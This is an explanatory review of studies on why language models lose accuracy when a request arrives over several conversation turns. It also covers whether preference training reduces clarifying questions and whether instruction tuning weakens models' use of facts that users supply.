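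The experiment covered six tasks: Python functions, database queries, API calls (commands to other software), maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. The team ran 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each version of each instruction, which produced over 200,000 conversations. In a manual check, errors in the simulation disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of cases.

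### How much models lose

Because a model's replies vary from run to run, Laban and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 100 and calculated three numbers from the ten runs of each instruction:

- Average performance, P, is the mean score.
- Aptitude, A, is the 90th percentile, or roughly what the model achieves in its best runs.
- Unreliability, U, is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good runs and bad ones.

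Every model did worse on every task when the details arrived over several turns, and average performance fell by 39%. When the same details arrived as a list in a single turn, models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. Over several turns, aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were typically 50 points apart.

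Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90% to 65% in their introduction, which is easy to confuse with the 39%. That fall is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. To get the 39%, the team calculated the share of its full-instruction score that each model lost on each task, then averaged those shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost 63% of its score on API calls (from 97.8 to 36.3) but only 16% on table captions (from 54.8 to 46.2). The 90% can't be an average over all six tasks, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that measure, averaged only 78 with full instructions. It is closer to strong models' scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers (code, database queries, API calls and maths).

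The small fall in aptitude doesn't rule out a large fall in how often the models succeed. On those four tasks, every run scores either 0 or 100, so a model can have high aptitude even if it usually fails. A model that solves the house problem in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it solves the problem in only two, both numbers stay the same, although it fails four times as often.

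Models can become unreliable even in very short conversations. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. In an extra translation task, however, spreading the text over several turns did no harm, presumably because the model could translate each new pair of sentences without changing its earlier translations. The difficulty seems to arise when a new detail changes the whole answer, such as when a user who wants a dinner suggestion mentions being vegan.

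Laban and colleagues believe that models do even worse with real people, because their simulated user always supplies every detail and never gives up in frustration. That is plausible but not certain, because real users in the WildChat logs often tell the assistant what is wrong with its answer, while this simulated user mostly moved on to the next detail.

### Four proposed causes and three weak remedies

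Laban and colleagues looked for patterns that went with failure and proposed four causes.

First, models answer too early. If the user has said only that Josh bought a house for $80,000 and sold it, the model has to invent a sale price to calculate his profit. In the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model's first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

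Models also seem to build on their own wrong answers. Their attempts usually grew longer as a conversation went on, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained code left over from earlier attempts.

A third problem is that models make less use of the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents on each turn. After eight turns, 20% of the citations in a summary were to documents from the last turn, 13% to those from the first, and only 8% to those from the second.

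Finally, models write too much. On five of the six tasks, they did better in conversations where their replies were short. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

All of this evidence is correlational, and the pattern for early answers may be partly an artefact. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so a successful first attempt always falls on the last turn. If the team measured progress by the turns that actually took place, they would have counted all those successes as late attempts.

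The team's attempts at repair are more informative. These are the average scores of two models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Several turns, with each message repeating all earlier details | 61.8 | 65.3 |
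| Several turns, then a final message listing everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Reminders helped, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in the last row than it did with the list alone in the second row. There, the latest message to the model contains the same details as the list, along with a notice that its earlier answers were wrong. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which includes those answers.

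A warning in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, helped even less. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. The model's average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of about 7 points on code and a loss of 6 on API calls.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-4o received the full instructions at once, setting its temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instructions arrived over several turns, its unreliability was still about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

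### Is the model guessing at an average user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but explain it differently. They argue that answering early is a sensible strategy for a model whose training rewarded helpfulness and often penalised evasive replies. But in their view, the model fills in missing details with what an average user would want, which may differ from what this user wants.

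They express this by writing the probability of a reply R in a context C as a sum over the user's possible intents I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C).

Here P(R | I) reflects how well the model carries out a request once the intent is clear, and P(I | C) reflects how well it works out the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think the model fails at the second. Users leave details out of the conversation, and a larger model would only become better at guessing what the average user wants.

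Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request instead of the original conversation. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model writes after comparing failed conversations with single messages that succeeded on the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the same four tasks with right or wrong answers:

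| Model | Full instruction | Several turns | Several turns with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The reported average for GPT-5.2 with full instructions is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. The mediator closed roughly 60% of the gap for each model.

The explanation fits the experiment less well. Missing information can explain why a model's first answer is wrong, but it can't explain a wrong last answer, because by then the user has given every detail needed to work out Josh's profit. The list condition shows that these details are enough.

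Liu and colleagues partly concede this later in their paper, writing that the model usually has the facts but can't tell how the user means them to apply. They had also tried Mem0, a memory system that looks up earlier facts, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. This small gain is good evidence against simple forgetting, but it also weakens their claim that the details are absent.

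The experiment also doesn't test whether the mediator adapts to a particular person, because the simulated conversations don't represent users with different habits. The example rules that Liu and colleagues publish would suit almost anyone. They require the mediator to collect the details the user gave, ignore the assistant's replies, and end with the user's question.

A plain list might work better than the mediator. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with the list in Laban and colleagues' experiment, which had no step for inferring the user's intent, compared with 73.9 with the mediator. This comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, for example in the order in which the user reveals details. Still, the mediator may help mainly because it gathers the user's details in one place and leaves out the assistant's earlier answers.

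Liu and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and reported that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. They take this constant loss as a sign that all models represent the average user in the same way. But 60% appears to be the share of performance the models kept. That share averages 61% across the 15 models, which matches the 39% loss, and Liu and colleagues put the drop at about 30% in their introduction. The share also varied, from 50.5% for OLMo 2 13B to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout. Even a constant loss would be weak evidence for a shared average user, since any weakness common to all the models could produce it.

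### How a model's own replies mislead it

If models rely too much on their earlier answers, removing those answers should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using the maths problems from the original study. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the problems the model now solved, it had originally invented a detail in an early turn and later treated it as a fact.

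The same thing happens in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later asked the model to use a different one, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies in 150 WildChat conversations, and a model judge found errors carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In the most common type, which is close to an intent-tracking failure, the model stuck to its earlier answer even though the user had corrected it or added new details.

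Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found any of the 96 errors in the three most common categories. This fits the idea that the content of the replies, not just their length, causes the errors. But the judge was looking for mistakes carried over from earlier replies, and the replacement had removed those replies.

A larger experiment gave more mixed results. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 simulated conversations covering the same six tasks. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most with API calls and did the most harm in coding,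 perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

The five models in that study lost an average of 0.186 when details arrived over several turns, and removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of that. The models' earlier answers are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even without them, a model still has to combine details from several messages, which may itself be difficult.

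Li and colleagues also selected 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. Where the task had a right or wrong answer, changing a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. That figure probably overstates the effect, because they tried about six replies per conversation and counted any success. Rerunning a conversation can also change the result by chance, so they compared edited conversations with unedited reruns for one model, Qwen3-14B. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference.

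Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *SeDT*, that models get lost because nothing in a conversation marks which messages matter. Their software scores each of the user's messages for relevance and adds the scores and labels to the history before the final answer. This improved results in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. However, the software also brings the user's details together again just before the model answers, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

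Gathering the details and removing the replies seem to work best together. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system that does both. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants, then checks the assistant's work against that description. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and any work that passed the check. GPT-5.4-mini got these results on all 107 database tasks:

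| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the assistant's replies | 69.2% |
| The rebuilt request | 75.7% |

The summary probably failed because it preserved the assistant's mistakes. The rebuilt request also did better than the user's messages joined together, so working out what the user means may help, as Liu and colleagues argue.

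The assistant's replies can mislead the reviewing model too. On a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy was 80% when the reviewer described the task from the user's messages alone. It fell to 40% when the reviewer could also see the assistant's replies, below the 60% with no reviewer. These were single runs on small sets of problems, but accuracy also fell sharply on code and database tasks.

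Removing the assistant's earlier replies causes problems when the user refers back to them. If the vegan user says she likes the second suggestion but wants it without nuts, the assistant needs to know what it suggested. The same study included a customer-service test in which the results of the agent's checks appeared only in its own turns. Removing those turns cut the success rate to zero for every model, and none of the study's methods did better than leaving the conversation unchanged.

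*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method meant to remove only the mistakes from an assistant's record of what it thinks the user requires. If a user wants a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. but the assistant records that it must leave before 6 p.m., the assistant will never suggest the right flight, however many other details the user adds. When the user rejects a suggestion, the method estimates which recorded requirement is most likely to be wrong, and either drops it or asks the user to confirm it. In free-form conversations, this cut the number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested.

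### Newer models

Newer models still do worse when a request arrives over several turns, though most of the evidence suggests that their losses are somewhat smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a rerun by Laban's team, in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues found a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model that is better at a task doesn't necessarily lose less when the details arrive gradually.

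GPT-5.2 is an exception to the improvement. It lost 47% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, more than GPT-4o-mini did. By contrast, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

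None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't test Liu and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF encourages models to answer too early. Other researchers have reduced the drop with further training, but that doesn't show that RLHF caused it, because further training can correct a mistake from any stage of the original training.

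## Does preference training reduce checking and asking?

If preference training pushes models to answer too early, it should also make them ask fewer questions. Shaikh and colleagues ran the first direct test of this in 2023, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. The models they tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

### Writing the expert's next message

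The team took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one person plays an expert. In the first, crowdworkers with some training supported people who described a personal problem. In the second, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. For each of the expert's messages, the team gave a model the preceding conversation and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist. The model wrote the next message, and the team compared it with the expert's.

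The model always continued the original human conversation, so its own earlier mistakes couldn't affect later messages. But nobody answered the model's questions, so the study can't show whether asking them would have helped.

GPT-4 labelled the messages for three kinds of grounding act:

- A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener has understood. When one person said that friends at work were upset about her leaving for a new job, the supporter asked if she was happy about the job.
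- A clarification checks what the other person meant. A student compared her role in her class to a president's, and the teacher asked if she meant a head girl.
- An acknowledgement, such as "I see", shows understanding and does nothing else.

Shaikh and colleagues used two measures. The base rate is the share of messages that contain a given act. Cohen's kappa measures whether the model and the human used the act at the same points in the conversation:

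κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the human and the model agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the act. Suppose the human asks a follow-up question in 30 of 100 messages and the model in 10. If the model placed its questions at random, about 3 would coincide with the human's, and about 63 messages would have a question from neither, so chance agreement is 66%. If all 10 of the model's questions coincided with the human's, agreement would be 80% and kappa would be 0.14/0.34, or 0.41. A model that asks much less often than people therefore can't get a high kappa, even if it asks only where they do.

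People don't agree perfectly either. The team had pairs of therapists and counsellors independently write the next message for 50 of the emotional-support contexts. Their kappas were about 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.30 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications. A realistic target for a model's kappa is therefore well below 1.

### How far GPT-3.5 fell short

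GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, it asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of messages, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters, and it never asked for clarification.

The drop varies a lot around the 77.5% average. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers (11.6% against 12.0%). The average also seems somewhat high. It is the mean of drops of 64.3% in follow-ups, 83.4% in acknowledgements and 84.8% in clarifications, but the published rates for the three collections give average drops of about 48% in follow-ups and 76% in acknowledgements.

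The definition of an acknowledgement also puts models that write long replies at a disadvantage, because the acknowledgement had to be the whole message. In one example, GPT-3.5 opened by saying it could understand why the person felt down, but this didn't count because other remarks followed.

Much of the gap is in empathy and follow-up questions rather than in checking what someone meant. The team read 160 cases in which the human used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 didn't. Of those they could classify, 44% lacked an empathetic acknowledgement, 39% a follow-up question, and 17% a clarification, the act that guards most directly against misreading a request.

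### Before and after preference training

OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to show where the gap comes from, so Shaikh and colleagues trained their own model. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open base model. They applied SFT on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of paired replies. They tested ten versions from each stage on the emotional-support conversations.

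During SFT, the correlation between the amount of training and agreement with people was close to zero. During DPO, it was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell in a straight line as training went on, so these figures show that the fall was fairly steady, but not how large it was.

These results are also weaker evidence than they look. All ten DPO versions come from a single training run, each continuing from the one before, so they are not independent tests. The team also began DPO from the SFT version with the highest agreement. Some of that version's lead was probably luck, which would make later versions look worse by comparison even if training had changed nothing. This problem affects the comparison between the SFT and DPO models more than the trend within DPO.

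The team also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO or PPO. The preference data came from people. The table gives the base rate of each act in the emotional-support conversations, with kappa in brackets. For the therapists and counsellors, kappa measures their agreement with each other.

| Who wrote the message | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
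|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

For the Llama models, Shaikh and colleagues report that kappa fell by an average of 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO, though the individual DPO figures give an average of about 46%. For Mistral, the confidence intervals for the SFT and DPO models overlap. But kappa was lower after preference training in all nine comparisons, which would be surprising if preference training had no effect.

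The base rates don't fall so consistently. Follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons, but after DPO, Mistral acknowledged more often than people did, and its clarification rate doubled. The doubling means little because it is at most a rise from about 5 messages to about 10, across 100 conversations of 22 messages each. Still, the three acts together rose from 32.6% of Mistral's messages to 36.0%, so preference training does not always reduce grounding acts.

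Estimates calculated from the published rates and kappas suggest that, after SFT, Mistral acknowledged at about 35% of the points where the human supporter did and at 9% of the others. After DPO, those figures were 39% and 16%. Most of the new acknowledgements came where the human had done something else, which is how Mistral's acknowledgement rate could rise while its agreement with the human fell.

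Follow-up questions changed differently. Where the human asked one, Mistral also asked one about 32% of the time after SFT and 26% after DPO. Where the human didn't, its rate fell from 15% to 12%. This looks more like a general drop in asking than a loss of the ability to tell when a question would fit.

### Do the preference data penalise questions?

Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data and found that 13.77% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to ask fewer questions.

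This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by removing the imbalance and retraining. Their search counted any question in a reply, including rhetorical ones. A reply with a question may also have lost for another reason, such as leaving out half of the answer. A language model rated the replies in UltraFeedback, so the count can't show that people dislike questions.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer replies without clarifying questions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict which of two replies people choose. One of their datasets was HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements that formed part of the Llama models' training data. In that dataset, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's chance of being chosen by 7 percentage points, after they controlled for length.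 They warn that a model trained on such data may learn to avoid all uncertainty, although the judges may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

The effect looks smaller on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, but this may be partly because of how it was scored. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from 2024 and found that ending with a follow-up question was among the five most discouraged of 40 traits, with a score of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score multiplies the strength of the preference by the share of pairs in which the two replies differ on the trait, so an uncommon trait always scores close to zero. If one pair in ten differed on this trait, −0.03 would mean that the reply with the question won 35% of those pairs.

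Many requests need no question, so neither result shows that voters were wrong to prefer a direct answer. A model would harm the vegan user if it learned from those requests to skip the question when it matters, but neither study separates requests that need a question from those that don't.

### Asking for more questions

Shaikh and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, instructing GPT-3.5 to ask clarification and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people said, but not to overdo it. In the emotional-support conversations, its follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%.

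With the instruction, kappa for follow-ups more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, which is higher than for any other model the team tested. The team describes the gain in agreement as minimal, which is true of acknowledgements, where kappa rose from 0.03 to 0.05, and of clarifications, where it fell slightly below zero. The rates and kappas again imply that GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups at about 64% of the points where people did, up from 18%, and at 34% of the other points, up from 8%. The instruction therefore produced many well-placed questions along with many unnecessary ones. This suggests that GPT-3.5 could place follow-ups somewhat better than it did by default.

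Training on human examples can also lead a model to overuse questions. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), a model given supervised fine-tuning on teachers' essay comments included questions in 41.5% of its own comments, compared with 27% of the teachers'. The study concludes that the model copied the form of the teachers' comments but not their judgement about when to use it.

### Evidence from newer models

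*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest newer comparison of models at different training stages, but it measures something broader than asking. It tests whether models hold back from a definite answer when they can't properly give one. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, points out that the weight is missing, or says it doesn't know.

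The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, released a version from each stage of training. In tests of these versions, the model held back from answering most kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with a false premise, more often as it went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO). But when the context lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight, the trained model held back less often than the base model, and the sharp drop came during SFT.

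That is hard to reconcile with the simple view that SFT is harmless and preference training causes the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's SFT data contained few requests with missing details, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them. The baseline may matter too. They compared SFT with a raw base model, which may fail to give a definite answer simply because it isn't yet an assistant, while the Mistral experiment compared SFT versions with each other. Kirichenko and colleagues also used an automatic judge with 88% accuracy to determine which responses counted as holding back.

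Tülu's final training stage, which comes after preference training and rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention. Two models trained for long reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Rewarding correct final answers does not teach a model to ask for a missing number if every training problem includes all the numbers. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning makes such models better at abstaining.

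Preference training can also make models better at asking. *TO-GATE* (2025) adapts DPO to whole conversations, training a model to favour those in which its questions revealed what the user wanted. The model did better than earlier methods on tests of finding out users' preferences. So whether DPO reduces asking, as it did on UltraFeedback, depends on which replies the training data mark as better.

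### Asking is not the same as using the answer

Even if we knew that preference training reduces questions, we would learn little about the lemon chicken case, because the vegan user has already stated her diet. Models can also learn to ask without becoming much better at using the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), SFT quickly taught a model when to ask for clarification, but improved its final answers much less. Even when the model correctly chose to ask about an ambiguous question, its final answer was often wrong. In some of these cases it had asked about the wrong detail, so not every wrong answer shows that it ignored what it had been told.

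Preference training can also make models better at using the information they are given. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), DPO on examples built for this purpose brought five models close to the maximum score for following the supplied text. That experiment used different models and data from the Mistral one, so it doesn't show that the same model asked fewer questions while getting better at using supplied text. But it does mean that a fall in questions after DPO doesn't tell us whether the model uses what the user has said.

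## Does tuning weaken the use of facts the user supplies?

Researchers have mostly studied how tuning affects models' use of what they are told by giving them documents and short passages rather than remarks about a user. Some tests require the model to find a sentence in a long text. Others measure context reliance, which is how far the model follows a text that contradicts something it learned in training. The vegan user's remark should also override what the model would otherwise write, but it doesn't contradict any fact the model learned.

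### Early evidence that tuning helps

InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 and stayed closer to text that came with the request. In tasks such as summarization, where everything in the reply should come from that text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

One example in the InstructGPT paper is a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time and wrote no list. InstructGPT also began with a baking time but then wrote the list. It included a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, though the recipe gives no amounts for either. InstructGPT also did worse when a request contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

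These comparisons still can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

### Context reliance can rise and then fall during SFT

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three common sets of example requests (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat), testing the models every 50 steps. In one test passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and Afghanistan moves its capital to Herat. A model that relies on the passage names Herat as the capital. Another test uses altered biographies of 500 real people. In a third, the model is asked to give a famous saying a different ending, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder".

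When the team trained Llama 2 on TULU, the model's reliance on passages like the one about Kabul rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. The team also describes an overall rise from 30% to 60%, followed by a fall to about 35%. Scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent it.

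At 35%, the tuned model still followed the text slightly more often than the base model. It had improved greatly early in SFT, then lost most of that gain. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to answer questions in the chat format.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the decline in reliance on supplied text. One was that the model memorised facts during SFT that contradicted the test passages, but reliance still declined on questions about capitals when they removed the examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca. The other was that too few examples included any supplied text, but reliance also declined when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca that included it.

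The decline depended on whether the model needed the supplied text to produce the reply. If a passage mentions that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to name her instrument. Goyal and colleagues call such an example context-critical. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model can give the same answer from memory. A training conversation in which a user says she is vegan and asks for a hummus recipe would be like the Einstein example. The usual recipe already suits her, so the model can learn to write that reply without using her remark.

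The team explains the rise and fall with a simplified one-layer model. Its input might be the supplied answer "Bangkok", the subject "Thailand" and the word "capital". Suppose a test supplies "Chiang Mai" instead. Leaving out the small contribution of the word "capital", the log of the odds that the model answers Chiang Mai rather than Bangkok is

A·u − B·w.

Here A and B are the weights the model puts on the supplied answer and on the subject. The number u is how strongly the supplied answer favours Chiang Mai, and w is how strongly the subject favours Bangkok, the answer the model has memorised.

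Early in SFT, the model makes its largest errors on context-critical examples, so these influence training most and push A up. Once the model handles them well, most of the remaining error comes from examples whose answers it already knows. It can reduce that error by putting more weight on the subject, so B rises at the expense of A. Goyal and colleagues prove that the odds of following the supplied answer rise after one training step and fall after the next, assuming a suitable step size and at least as many context-critical examples as examples of the other kind. The proof doesn't establish that large networks work this way, but it predicts what should happen if a developer removes the examples that don't need the context.

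The team tested this by removing the 25% of examples whose replies the model could predict best without the supplied text. Context reliance then barely declined on Alpaca and did not decline on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. But the model trained on the filtered Alpaca did worse on standard tests. This kind of filtering is also difficult because many training sets don't separate the request from the supporting information. In a conversation, for example, a developer would first have to work out which of the user's earlier remarks might matter.

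Two other remedies helped less. Adding examples whose supplied text contradicts known facts improved results on the altered biographies but not on the altered sayings, and it cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Training only the parts of the network that determine how much weight each earlier word gets helped with the passages about world events but not with the biographies or sayings.

### Retrieval and the chat template

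In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a test in which the text didn't contradict what the model had learned in training. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text, then asked a question that the sentence answered. They ran 400 of these tests on the base and official tuned versions of eight open models and counted how many of the sentence's keywords appeared in each answer.

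Recall fell in six of the eight models after tuning, by between 0.4 and 15.3 percentage points. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%. When the team removed the chat template, the markers that show who said what, that tuned model's recall rose to 99.3%. Removing the template improved recall in all eight tuned models. Of the six that had got worse, two recovered all of the lost recall and the other four recovered between 37% and 96% of it.

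So tuning had not erased the ability to find the sentence. But removing the template isn't practical, because an assistant needs it to distinguish the user's messages from its own.

To see what the template changed, Wang and colleagues measured attention, the weights a model gives to information from earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The team measured the head in one middle layer that put the most weight on the user's text. With the template, the share of attention on the user's text fell in every model, while the share on the assistant's text rose. Several models showed this change at lengths where they still found the hidden sentence every time, so lower attention to the user's text doesn't always lead to failure.

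In selected heads of two Llama 2 chat models, the team then multiplied the attention on everything except the user's text by a number below one and rescaled the weights to add up to one. With the template, the 13B model's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. The change recovered just under half of the recall lost to the template, though this is probably a slight overestimate because the team chose the strength that worked best on this same test. With this change, both models did slightly worse on DROP, a test that requires arithmetic or sorting with facts from a passage.

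Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training replies that don't depend on what the user supplied. They scored each reply by the average attention its tokens gave to all the user's messages so far, and classed it as context-dependent if the score was above 0.6. Only 10% to 23% of the replies in three popular training sets qualified. As a remedy, the team added a special marker to the requests that led to context-dependent replies, trained on the full set, and then added the marker to every test question.

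With the marker, accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine combinations of model and training set, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall of the hidden sentence rose from 33.8% to 70.1% for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT conversations. But scores on MT-Bench, a general test of reply quality, fell in three of the nine combinations.

A user or programmer also has to decide when to add the marker. They would probably leave it out of a request for a quick dinner idea, which seems to need no context, even though the remark about being vegan matters there. Adding the marker to every message would avoid that decision but could make other replies worse.

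The marker experiments used only SFT. The eight official releases included Llama models that had also had preference training, so their losses could come from either stage. The choice of SFT examples alone can make a large difference. Without the marker, Llama 2 7B's recall was 33.8% after training on ShareGPT and 98.5% after training on UltraChat.

Feng and colleagues found a gap between recalling facts and applying them. Hidden-sentence tests measure something closer to recall, so better retrieval would not necessarily close that gap.

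### When a model should reject the supplied text

A model fails Goyal and colleagues' test if it names Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan after reading about Herat, even though Kabul is the true answer. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuned models reject false statements in general or only unsupported ones. They compared the base and tuned versions of three small open models on several hundred facts, mostly about which sport an athlete plays.

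Each false claim had a short and a long form. The short form was a single sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The long form was a coherent passage with invented supporting details, such as Messi having joined the NBA. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
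|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to follow a bare false claim. Pandere and colleagues see this as sensible caution, with the drawback that a tuned model may also reject a short true update. The caution offers little protection against well-written misinformation, since the tuned models still followed most of the coherent passages.

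The short-form prompt states the false claim and then begins the same sentence again, so a base model may follow the claim just by copying it. The passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end by asking the question directly, so their greater influence may come from repetition or format as well as from the supporting details.

How researchers prompt the base model may also explain why Goyal and colleagues found a small net gain for Llama 2 while Pandere and colleagues found a large loss. A base model can easily complete a repeated sentence but has more trouble answering a question in a chat format. The chat template accounts for much of the loss on the hidden-sentence test, but it can't explain the differences in Pandere and colleagues' table because they didn't use one.

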